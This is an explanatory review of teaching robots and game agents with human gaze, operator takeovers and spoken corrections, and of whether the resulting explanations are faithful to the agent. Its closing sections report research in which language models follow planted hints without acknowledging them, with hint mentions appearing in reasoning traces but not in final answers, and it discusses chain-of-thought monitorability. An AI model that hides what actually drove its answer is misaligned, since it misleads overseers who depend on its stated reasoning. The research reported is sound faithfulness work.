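Marking images takes effort, but a teacher already looks at the important places while she demonstrates a task. An eye tracker can record her gaze for use as a teaching cue.

Most research on gaze concerns imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a network learns to predict an expert's action from each recorded image. It gets no rewards and never tries out actions itself, so it is prone to causal confusion, which means relying on something that merely accompanies the right action. In the standard example, the recordings show a dashboard indicator that is on whenever the driver is braking, so the network can learn to brake when the indicator is on and ignore the traffic lights. A reinforcement learning agent that made this mistake would be penalised for the resulting crashes.

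*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's gaze to prevent this. It turns the recorded gaze into a map with a bright spot wherever the expert looked. Each frame's map also includes glances from shortly before and after, because people remember what they have just seen and look ahead to what they will need next. In the Atari experiments, each frame of distance multiplies a glance's strength by 0.7, so a glance two frames away has 0.49 times the strength of one in the current frame.

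The program then computes where the policy's image-processing layers are most active and compares the result with the gaze map:

L = L_BC + λ × average of (activity − gaze)²

L_BC is the ordinary loss for predicting the wrong action, and the average is over all pixels. Training now penalizes activity at the dashboard, where the driver rarely looks. The car doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

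Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that such a policy would be unaffected by irrelevant features under two conditions. The expert's gaze must not depend on those features, and the gaze map must contain everything the policy needs from the image. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a driver may look at the same spot whether the light is red or green, so the policy also needs to know what is there. The proof therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that the trained policy will be unaffected by irrelevant features.

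The experiments covered 15 Atari games, with 1,160 minutes of human play. In a second version of each game, the screen also showed the player's previous action, a false clue that the agent could easily learn to rely on, like the brake indicator. The table gives the average gain in score over plain behaviour cloning.

| Method | Normal games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting gaze as a second task (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
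| Hiding random objects, without gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Randomly switching off units, guided by gaze (GMD) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL and GMD together | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL helped most where there was a false clue to avoid, as one would expect if it reduces causal confusion, but it didn't remove the problem. In Demon Attack, the false clue cut the score of plain behaviour cloning from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437. The method also isn't designed for confusion over time, in which a policy learns to repeat its last action because experts often do.

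The abstract's figure of "179% more" improvement than other methods compares the sizes of the improvements, not the final scores. In the normal games, GABRIL's 13.0% improvement is 150% more than GRIL's 5.2%, but their average scores differ by only about 7%. In a driving simulator, with 71 minutes of recorded driving, GABRIL improved the driving score by about 8 points on both training routes and new ones.

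### Whether the policy really uses what people look at

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also present GABRIL's activity map as an explanation for users. In an example on the project page for *GABRIL* (2025), a car is about to turn left. GABRIL's map covers the oncoming cars and the traffic light ahead, while the map from plain behaviour cloning covers the lights for the side road. The behaviour cloning map is useful because it exposes a mistake. GABRIL's map is harder to interpret because training forced it to resemble human gaze, and later layers of the network could still base the action on weaker activity elsewhere. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) makes the related point that gaze methods of this kind leave the neural policy opaque.

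How researchers measure attention matters, as two results show. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the overlap between a robot policy's ten most attended patches and human gaze rose from 19% to 51%, but the training had aimed at this kind of match. In *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) used a separate test, blurring one region at a time and measuring how much the driving agent's output changed. By this measure, the overlap with gaze rose only from 0.12 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second measure is better evidence because it depends on what the policy does.

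Biswas and colleagues also trained their car with a loss that requires blurring the places where the driver looked to change the network's output more than blurring everything else does. The car therefore has to respond to the regions that matter as well as ignore the others, while EXPAND's boxes don't require the agent to respond to the relevant regions. The car's driving score was 9.61 with gaze, up from 7.81 with the same recordings but no gaze.

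Gaze also misses some of the information players need. In Enduro, players mostly watch the road ahead and rarely look at their own car, although they need to know where it is. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, gave reinforcement learning agents only the parts of the image that people look at, about a sixth of the image features. Across six Atari games, these agents averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the performance of an agent with the full image.

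Agents did much better with a different map of the same size. Krauss and Yairi trained a network to predict players' actions from as few features as possible and kept the ones it needed. Agents limited to these features averaged 1.10, not significantly different from agents that saw the full image. People's actions may thus reveal more about what matters than their gaze does, at least when the map cuts out everything else.

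An agent may also have good reasons to look where people don't. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared attention maps of PPO agents with predicted human gaze in six Atari games. The correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after, and it rose along with the agents' scores, which suggests that people's gaze contains useful hints. But in Breakout, agents that gave distant rewards nearly full weight focused on the number of lives left, which people can remember and rarely check.

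Gaze therefore seems to work better as a hint than as a filter. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, found this with real robot arms that learned by imitation. They recorded the gaze of 20 people operating the robot through its cameras, then penalized the robot's model when its attention differed from that gaze. Over 18 tasks, success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. In six tasks where they varied the penalty's strength, a very weak penalty raised success from 59.5% to 73.5%, but one 10,000 times as strong lowered it to 38.0%.

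The use of gaze is also spreading beyond robots and games. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026), a model trained with gaze data to reason about images followed human viewing more closely throughout the viewing than a model trained without it.

### When a model supplies the map

Eye trackers are expensive and hard to use outside a laboratory. *AutoFocus-IL*, by Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, also uses imitation learning, but replaces eye trackers with a vision-language model, which can describe images and answer questions about them.

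The model first looks at a sample of frames from a demonstration and writes a description of the task and a list of objects that might appear. An object detector finds these objects in every frame. The program then divides the demonstration into stretches in which the same objects stay in view. For the first frame of each stretch, it gives the model the image, the task description and the action the expert took, and asks which objects were important for deciding on that action. The chosen objects become bright spots on a map g, and training adds a penalty for activity ψ outside them:

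L = L_BC + λ ‖(1 − g) ψ²‖

Where g is 1, activity costs nothing. Unlike GABRIL, the method doesn't require the policy to be active everywhere on the map.

Gong and colleagues tested this on GABRIL's driving recordings, without the gaze data. The table gives driving scores in percent, averaged over 20 drives. For the lower two rows, on-screen icons showed the car's previous action.

| | Behaviour cloning | GABRIL | Best gaze method | AutoFocus-IL |
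|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes | 47.8 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 62.4 |
| New routes | 12.2 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 30.2 |
| Familiar routes, with icons | 32.8 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| New routes, with icons | 8.8 | 19.7 | 21.9 | 26.8 |

AutoFocus-IL beat GABRIL in every row. Its lead over the best gaze method was smaller than its own standard error in the second and third rows, so it is safer to conclude that it does at least as well as human gaze on this task. With a real robot arm, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts at lifting a toy carrot or pulling a pot, compared with 8 of 40 for behaviour cloning. The researchers had no gaze data for the robot tasks, so they could not compare it with gaze methods there.

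Pani and colleagues found the opposite. Their robots succeeded 73.5% of the time with human gaze and 67.2% with machine-made maps. But those maps came from a program that estimates where people would look, whereas the vision-language model in AutoFocus-IL uses the task and the action to pick out whole objects that could justify that action.

The map is the model's guess, made afterwards, at why a person might have acted as the driver did, much like the rationales for Frogger. It isn't the driver's own explanation, because the model has no information about what the driver noticed, or the car's, because the program makes the map before the car has learned anything. If a driver brakes for a cyclist and the model picks the traffic light, the car learns to attend to the light. A user who later inspects the car's activity map may find it sensible, even though it reflects a reason the driver never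 had.

One advantage of the model's choices over gaze, as a record of training, is that they name objects. An engineer can see that the model selected "bicyclist" at a certain moment, whereas an eye tracker stores only coordinates. In *Gaze on the Prize* (2025), a reinforcement learning agent instead learns where to look from its own returns. Its attention then reflects what earned reward, but comes with no human account of why.

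The model's errors can also persist. Because it evaluates only the first frame of each stretch, it may classify a pedestrian standing on the pavement as irrelevant. If she then steps into the road while the same objects remain in view, the map still leaves her out, and training penalises the car for attending to her.

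## Human corrections in the training of real robots

A teacher who sees a robot arm about to jam a memory card against its slot can briefly take over the controls or tell the robot what to do instead. Both are corrective feedback because they supply a better action. A takeover leaves only a record of movements, without words. When the teacher speaks the correction, the robot may be able to use those words again.

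### Taking over the controls

Researchers first used takeovers in imitation learning. A robot that copies demonstrations makes small errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations never covered, where it makes bigger ones. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe a remedy called DAgger, which collects demonstrations in the states the robot itself reaches. In a variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when it does badly, and the robot learns to copy that person's actions.

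In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used takeovers for reinforcement learning instead. In their system, HIL-SERL, the operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse, and her action replaces the robot's while she intervenes. The computer records the state, her action, the next state and the reward. An image classifier gives a positive reward only once the task is complete.

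These records go into two stores. The first starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the second holds what happens during training. The operator's actions go into both stores, the robot's own actions go only into the second, and each training batch takes half its examples from each store. If the stores hold 2,000 and 20,000 steps and a batch takes 100 from each, one of the operator's steps appears 100/2,000 + 100/20,000 = 0.055 times per batch on average. One of the robot's steps appears 0.005 times, so the robot learns from each of the operator's steps 11 times as often as from each of its own.

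But HIL-SERL updates the value of every recorded action, including hers, much as Q-learning does, instead of treating her action as correct. A correction therefore gains a high value only if it leads towards success, and the robot can later replace a clumsy correction with something better. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task in one long takeover, because this makes the value estimates too optimistic and can destabilise training.

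The table gives success rates for five of the 12 tasks, each measured across 100 trials. The imitation learner (HG-DAgger) had about as many demonstrations and corrections as HIL-SERL. The version without corrections had 200 demonstrations to compensate.

| Task | Hours of training | Imitation with corrections | Reinforcement learning without corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 48% | 100% |
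| Fitting a dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | not tested | 100% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | not tested | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | not tested | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 tasks and took 5.4 seconds per attempt, while imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds. Reinforcement learning without corrections also reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, a movement too fast for an operator to correct easily. The robot failed at all three tasks that Luo and colleagues tested with neither demonstrations nor corrections.

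Success rates measured during training can overstate a policy's ability, because an attempt that a person rescued still counts as a success. Luo and colleagues point out that their training curves probably overstate HG-DAgger's performance for this reason. The share of time the operator was in control is more informative. It fell to zero with HIL-SERL but didn't fall consistently with HG-DAgger.

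### Corrections for large pretrained models

HIL-SERL trains a small network for each task. More recent systems start from a vision-language-action model that can already do many tasks fairly well. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) at the company Physical Intelligence improved such a model with a reinforcement learning method called RECAP.

RECAP first trains a value function V to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number. It then uses V to estimate the advantage of each short stretch of movement:

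A = rewards during the stretch + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Each step earns a reward of −1. If 100 steps remain before a ten-step stretch and 80 remain after it, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10. If the robot instead crumples the shirt it is folding during those steps and 120 steps remain, the advantage is −30. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the training example; otherwise it adds "Advantage: negative". The model learns what both kinds of movement look like, and after training it always receives the positive label.

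Human corrections get the positive label whatever the value function predicts. This assumes more than HIL-SERL does, since even a slow or awkward correction counts as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that interrupting a robot can be disruptive. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and rely on the robot's own attempts for other improvements.

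In each of two rounds of training on assembling cardboard boxes, researchers collected 600 attempts without help and 360 with human takeovers. Afterwards the robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, and the second round doubled the number it finished per hour. But the robot also learned to fold T-shirts and shorts without any takeovers, passing 90% success after one round of 300 attempts. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, it reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts, also without takeovers. The main experiments don't include a box-folding robot trained without corrections, so it isn't clear how much the assisted attempts contributed.

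Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, leave the large model unchanged and train a small network to adjust the movements it proposes. The small network minimises

L = −Q(x, a) + β ‖a − ã‖²

Here x is a compressed description of the situation, a is the small network's movement, and ã is the large model's proposal. The first term rewards movements that lead to success, and the second keeps them close to the proposal. When an operator takes over, the program records her movement as the one performed and also stores it in place of ã. The robot therefore learns how well her movement worked, and the second term also trains it to move as she did.

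Training used between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data per task, on top of one to ten hours of demonstrations. Success at driving a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. The large model could already plug in a charger or an Ethernet cable reliably, but after training the robot was about three times as fast in the most delicate phase of these tasks.

HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task. It chooses one tiny movement at a time, and here it had to choose hundreds before receiving any reward. Its perfect scores in the earlier study therefore don't guarantee success on other robots and tasks. Imitation learning from the operators' interventions succeeded about as often as the new method but improved speed much less. Xu and colleagues removed four parts of their system one at a time to measure what each contributed, but they didn't do this for the corrections.

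Several other systems use takeovers, including three listed in *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026). ConRFT combines imitation with Q-learning, HAPO uses takeovers to steer a pretrained model away from bad movements, and RaC learns from corrections how to recover from mistakes in long tasks. *ReF-HIL*, a reinforcement learning method, shapes the value function around the operator's actions. It was tested on five tasks with a real arm, starting from 20 demonstrations each. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticizes existing systems for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task instead of separating its stages. *RL Token* already partly separates them, because an operator switches on the small network only for the delicate phase.

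### What a log of takeovers can explain

A takeover log records when an operator decided to step in, so it is only partly a list of the robot's former weaknesses. Luo and colleagues found that robots improve faster when operators make specific corrections and otherwise let them explore, so a good operator deliberately lets some mistakes happen. An operator may also interrupt a movement that would have succeeded.

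The log does record what she did instead. If it also contains the action the robot was about to take, an engineer can compare the two and see, for example, that she tilted the memory card two degrees further. Like the counterfactual "zone 1 would have been right", this comparison identifies a better action but not the reason for it. She may have tilted the card because it had slipped in the gripper, or because she always holds cards that way.

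*RL Token* makes even this comparison harder, because the operator's movement overwrites the large model's proposal in the training data. The large model doesn't change during this training, so an engineer who kept the camera images can rerun it to see what it would probably have proposed. In HIL-SERL, the whole policy keeps changing, so she would need a copy saved at the time of the correction.

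The log is least useful for explaining how the finished robot behaves. When the large model plugged in an Ethernet cable, it often approached the port, backed off and tried again. After training, the robot pushed the connector in smoothly, and if it caught, kept pushing and wiggled it. Xu and colleagues found no such wiggling in the demonstrations and attribute it to the robot's own exploration. Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration.

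The dashboard robot failed without corrections, which is good evidence that the corrections mattered as a whole. But tracing one behaviour to one correction would still require retraining the robot without that correction.

The learned value functions can explain more. Luo and colleagues added small random changes to the robot's action in each state and calculated how much its estimated value varied:

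Var[ Q(s, a + ε) ]

When the card is high above the slot, moving slightly to the left hardly changes the chance of success, so the variance is small. Just before the card enters the slot, the same move could ruin the attempt, so the variance is large. Luo and colleagues call these high-variance states critical. In the memory card task, the critical states formed a funnel leading to the slot, which became clearer as training progressed. A map of these states shows where precision matters according to the robot's own estimates, including places where nobody ever intervened.

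RECAP's value function can similarly produce a graph of expected progress over time. In one laundry video, the graph drops when the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt, then rises as the robot recovers. In another video, it drops when the robot knocks over a water filter. An engineer can use the graph to find mistakes without watching hours of video, though it doesn't show why the arm swung up.

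In one case, the operator's interventions do become part of what the trained robot can report. During training with *RL Token*, the operator decides when to hand control from the large model to the small network. Xu and colleagues can use these decisions as labels to train the large model to predict when to switch. The robot's switch then indicates, roughly, that the delicate part of the task is starting. This accurately describes what the robot is doing, because the switch changes which network is in control.

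### Sorting a spoken correction into three signals

Speech can carry several kinds of teaching cue at once. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024), a teacher watches a small wheeled robot move left and says, "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" The paper's system, ECLAIR, uses a language model to separate this into an evaluation (−1), a correction ("right") and guidance for the next move ("up").

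Each part affects the robot's Q-learning differently. The evaluation moves the value of the action the robot took towards −1, as in value shaping. The correction moves the value of the action it should have taken towards +1, as if the robot had taken it and the teacher had approved. If both values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1, "left" drops to −0.1 and "right" rises to 0.1. The guidance makes the robot go up next, as in decision biasing, but doesn't itself change any values. The teacher can then approve or disapprove of the result.

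Twelve people taught the robot to fetch a cube and put it in the right place on a grid of 25 squares. Each person had eight attempts with ECLAIR and eight with TAMER, and gave feedback by pressing buttons marked "correct" and "wrong". With ECLAIR, the robot came close to expert performance within the first few attempts, while with TAMER it mostly succeeded only towards the end. Tarakli and colleagues report that ECLAIR was over 70% more effective than TAMER across the session. People gave more advice with ECLAIR than with TAMER at first, but less from the third attempt on.

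ECLAIR's users could name actions and TAMER's could not, so the comparison doesn't show that speech itself was better. Buttons for "right" and "up" might have worked just as well in such a simple task. People mostly used evaluation and guidance and made few corrections, probably because good guidance prevented mistakes. The evidence that the language model sorts advice reliably is limited. Accuracy stayed stable when Tarakli and colleagues reworded the prompt or translated the advice into Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish, but they tested only 20 pieces of advice.

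Like the version of Sophie's Kitchen with a guidance channel, ECLAIR separates judgements on past actions from suggestions for future ones. However, it has no category for reasons. If the teacher says "you should have gone right, because the cube is there", the robot keeps the direction but not the reason. The sorted advice is also lost unless someone saves it.

### A correction that the robot repeats later

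Some robots can learn from a teacher's exact words because they use sentences to control their movements. An upper-level model produces a short command based on the scene, and a lower-level model turns the command into movement. A teacher can give a spoken command in place of the upper-level model, which can then learn from it.

In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a robot had to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Told only to load the sweet potato, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several coached attempts, engineers trained an upper level on the person's instructions, and the robot then did the task on its own much more successfully than before. The announcement shows this in videos but gives no success rates for this task.

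In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the upper level learns by imitation, copying sentences instead of movements. Each training example contains the robot's observations, the overall task, the instructions so far and the teacher's next instruction. The lower level also learns by imitation, though some of its training data came from robots trained with RECAP.

The following example is invented, but it follows the steps of the published method. The robot reaches for the sweet potato while the air fryer is still closed. Its upper level gives "pick up the sweet potato" a probability of 0.7 and "pull out the basket" only 0.1. The teacher says "pull out the basket". The lower level can already follow this kind of command, so the robot obeys at once, before any further training.

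The computer stores her sentence with the camera images, the task and the earlier instructions. Training then minimises

L = −log P(sentence | observations, task, earlier instructions)

For a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training on this and similar examples might raise the probability to 0.8, which lowers the loss to 0.22. The next time the robot encounters a closed air fryer, the upper level produces "pull out the basket" without anyone having to speak. The lower level receives that sentence, and the robot opens the air fryer first. A screen or loudspeaker could present the same sentence to anyone nearby.

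Fukuchi and colleagues' rocket also reused its teacher's words, but a separate program chose them by predicting where the rocket was going. Here the sentence comes before the movement and helps produce it. The coaching log is also short, so an engineer can find each time the teacher said "pull out the basket" and retrain the upper level without those entries.

The sentence still explains only part of what happens. The robot can announce that it will pull out the basket, but it hasn't learned why, for example that the food has to go inside. The sentence also leaves out how to carry out the step. Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, so they can also give the lower level a generated picture of how the scene should look a moment later. Two robots could then announce the same step but carry it out differently if they received different pictures.

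The teacher's coaching can account for the order of the steps, but not for the robot's ability to perform them. Physical Intelligence searched its training data for anything involving air fryers and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with some data from a public collection. These examples looked quite different from what the robot was now doing. The company thinks the robot combined them with knowledge from the web.

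This kind of coaching also works only for commands the lower level can follow. A robot that understands "pull out the basket" but not "hold the handle lower down" can learn a new order of steps from speech, but not a better grip. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary task instructions limit how far an upper level can steer a robot's movements, so they train lower levels on artificial commands with varying amounts of detail.

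### Text that the robot writes before it moves

The model trained with RECAP combines both levels in one network. According to the preprint by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), the model receives a request such as "make me an espresso", writes the next step as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates movements based on both this text and the camera images. This is a brief form of written reasoning that breaks a request into steps without justifying them.

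Such text lets people intervene before the robot moves. With *π0.7*, a person can supply the next step herself instead of leaving it to the upper level. If the robot writes "pick up the coffee cup" when the cup is dirty, she can replace this with "pick up the clean cup" and see whether the robot reaches for a different one. Taking over with a 3D mouse could produce the same movement, but would leave no record that cleanliness was the issue.

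Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell whether the movements really follow the text. In RECAP's training examples, the label "Advantage: positive" comes after the written step and before the movements, so it affects only how the model moves. The model also updates its text less often than its movements. After training, it may therefore pick up a cup faster or with a different grip while still writing "pick up the coffee cup", and a user reading that text would have no sign that anything had changed.

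## Whether such explanations are true to the agent and useful to people

An explanation made from a teacher's signals may describe what she wanted rather than what the agent computes. Her signals describe the task as she sees it, but the agent learns from reward, which depends on what it does and not on whether it shares her reasons. A mild case is a robot that learns a new grip but still writes "pick up the coffee cup."

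### How a teacher's words can misdescribe an agent

The agent may have found a different policy that earns the same reward, like the sorting robot that learned to go by colour because every patterned object in its training was red. If every plain object was blue, a robot that goes by pattern would behave identically on those objects. More training on them can't separate the two, because neither robot makes a mistake.

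Reinforcement learning can also improve an agent's behaviour without improving the reasoning it states. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. One version was trained only on annotated demonstrations, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. Across 200 driving scenes, the second version often planned a better path even where an annotator judged its reasoning to be worse or no different.

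In other cases, the explainer is a separate program with no access to the agent's values, as in State2Explanation and the Frogger rationales. Another approach trains a second, readable policy to imitate the opaque one, and Saulières lists 34 such works. Successful imitation is weak evidence that the readable policy shows why the agent acted. A decision tree could match every logged action of the colour-sorting robot with the single question "Is it patterned?"

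The teacher's vocabulary also limits the explanations, because the agent may do something she has no word for. No demonstrator had wiggled an Ethernet plug into its port, so there was no instruction for wiggling when the robot began to do it. A program that chooses from a fixed list, like State2Explanation, has to give a reason even when none fits. It could be changed to decline to answer when the nearest sentence is too far from the move, and to save the case for the teacher to name. That would help only if she could see what the saved cases have in common.

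### Two tests on a sorting robot

Testers can tell some of these cases apart by experiment. Suppose three robots learned to sort cups from examples of only two kinds, striped red and plain blue. In the table, the first column of results is for a robot that sorts by pattern, the second for one that sorts by colour, and the third for one that puts anything striped or red in zone 3. All three robots state the teacher's rule, that striped cups go in zone 3 and plain cups in zone 1.

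| Cup | Pattern robot | Colour robot | Striped-or-red robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red (familiar) | Zone 3 | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |
| Plain blue (familiar) | Zone 1 | Zone 1 | Zone 1 |
| Plain red (new) | Zone 1 | Zone 3 | Zone 3 |
| Striped blue (new) | Zone 3 | Zone 1 | Zone 3 |

One test is to change only the feature that the explanation cites. If a plain red cup replaces the striped red one, the pattern robot switches to zone 1, as its explanation implies, and the colour robot doesn't.

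The striped-or-red robot doesn't switch either, although pattern affects it. If stripes are added to the plain blue cup, the robot puts it in zone 3 instead of zone 1. When either of two features is enough for an action, removing one changes nothing if the other is still present. A tester therefore has to try the change on several different objects before concluding that a feature has no effect.

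The other test is to see whether the explanation helps someone predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this as the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Someone who has only watched the robots sort the familiar cups can't tell whether pattern or colour matters, so on average she will predict correctly for half of the new cups. If she trusts the explanation, she will predict zone 1 for the plain red cup and zone 3 for the striped blue one. Both predictions are right for the pattern robot (a gain of 50 percentage points), both are wrong for the colour robot (a loss of 50 points), and one is right for the striped-or-red robot (no gain). Testing her on familiar cups would not have shown these differences, because all three robots sort them the same way.

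*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this measure to language models, using other models to make the predictions. It finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict how it will answer related questions. But an explanation can improve predictions without describing how the agent decides. Fukuchi and colleagues' forecasts of where the rocket will land could do this.

Changing a feature is easy with cups but harder with images. Researchers usually blur or paint over part of the picture, which can produce an image unlike anything the agent saw in training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results depend on how large the altered regions are, what replaces them and which output the tester measures.

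Sentences are also harder to test than attention maps. Every score in an attention map belongs to a particular region, so a tester knows what to remove. But as *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out, a sentence can mention things that are not in the input. If the Frogger program writes that the frog moved to have more time to react, no group of pixels corresponds to "more time", so the tester first has to decide what change to the game would remove that reason.

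### Attention maps as evidence about game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used attention maps to explain reinforcement learning agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on such maps, all from 11 of the papers. Researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus in every claim, and in 40 they also suggested what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further evidence. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

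Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own in versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state instead of editing the picture. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The agent's map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If it had, the bright spot should have followed the tunnel when the bricks were moved sideways, but it faded when they moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't preserve the pattern either.

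This test tracked the map, not where the agent sent the ball. It shows that the bright spot was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels, but the agent may still have done so.

In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance changed, and it often died early, so it depended on the display in some way. The four changes harmed performance by different amounts, but the saliency map stayed much the same under all of them. Someone looking at the map could have guessed that the score mattered but not how the agent used it.

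The last claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach the player, which is how it looked to the researchers. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on brightness.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that attention maps can suggest hypotheses but can't confirm them. They tested only one kind of agent in two games, but the misleading map in Breakout looked sensible, so the maps that methods like GABRIL and Concept-PPO train to resemble human attention could mislead people too.

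Later work has tried to improve both the maps and the tests. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents VisionMask, which learns to produce a separate map for each action. In six environments, it scored higher on faithfulness than the five methods it was compared with. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that compares such methods on fidelity, stability and computing time. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the field's use of attention maps as mainly exploratory, and proposes a more systematic way to study agents' attention.

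### Written reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Language models that write out their reasoning seem to offer a better explanation than a map does, but the text can omit what determined the answer. A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has probably left out a cause. This test changes something the explanation doesn't cite, whereas swapping the striped cup for a plain one changes something it does cite.

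*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested 30 models with six kinds of hint. The models still followed hints, though less often when the hints were wrong, and they often didn't acknowledge using them. All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second try without any help. After the researchers removed such questions, the median gap was 19 points.

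The newest GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following incorrect hints but rarely mentioned them. Outsiders can see only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned the hints more often. The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which model judges the transcripts. Claude 3 Opus found much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts, and nobody had labelled them independently to check which was right.

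What people learn from an explanation also depends on which text they read. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in 0.0% of its final answers, so a user who sees only the answers would not learn about the hint.

Training can reduce such omissions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model's reasoning so that a reader can predict what the model would answer if the question were slightly different. In one example, a model answered "no" to a moral question because the user had expressed an opinion, but its reasoning didn't mention this. After training, the model argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user and then answered "no". A reader could then predict that it would answer "yes" if the user hadn't expressed an opinion.

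According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publicly report some faithfulness tests of their commercial models but run them differently, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### Making the explanation part of the decision

The obvious way to address these problems is to make the agent base its decision on the explanation, as a concept bottleneck does. Robots that write a plan before they move use the same idea, with sentences in place of concepts.

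Foutter and colleagues define what such a robot would have to do. Their driving model goes through a chain of steps:

camera images → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → path

The chain is faithful in the strict sense if someone can overwrite any step and everything after it follows from the new text alone. For example, if a tester replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the original images must not influence that action.

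A competent driving agent can hardly meet this condition literally. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a car that planned its path from those words alone would follow the same path at every junction. The part of the network that plans the path therefore needs the images too, but it could then plan from the images alone and ignore the text.

As a practical substitute, Foutter and colleagues check whether five pairs of steps are consistent with each other, for example whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre. They score each check 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so the result is 1 only if all five checks pass. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be true to the agent, because a policy could write a consistent explanation and compute its path some other way.

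The researchers trained a model called Pinocchio to judge consistency and rewarded the driving model for favourable judgements. In about 20,000 unfamiliar scenes, 61.4% of the driving model's chains were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% after training for accuracy alone, but the average error in its paths was about 4% higher. The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. They report that their model responded appropriately, in both words and path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5 (7.6% compared with 4.6%), which is a difference between about five scenes and about three.

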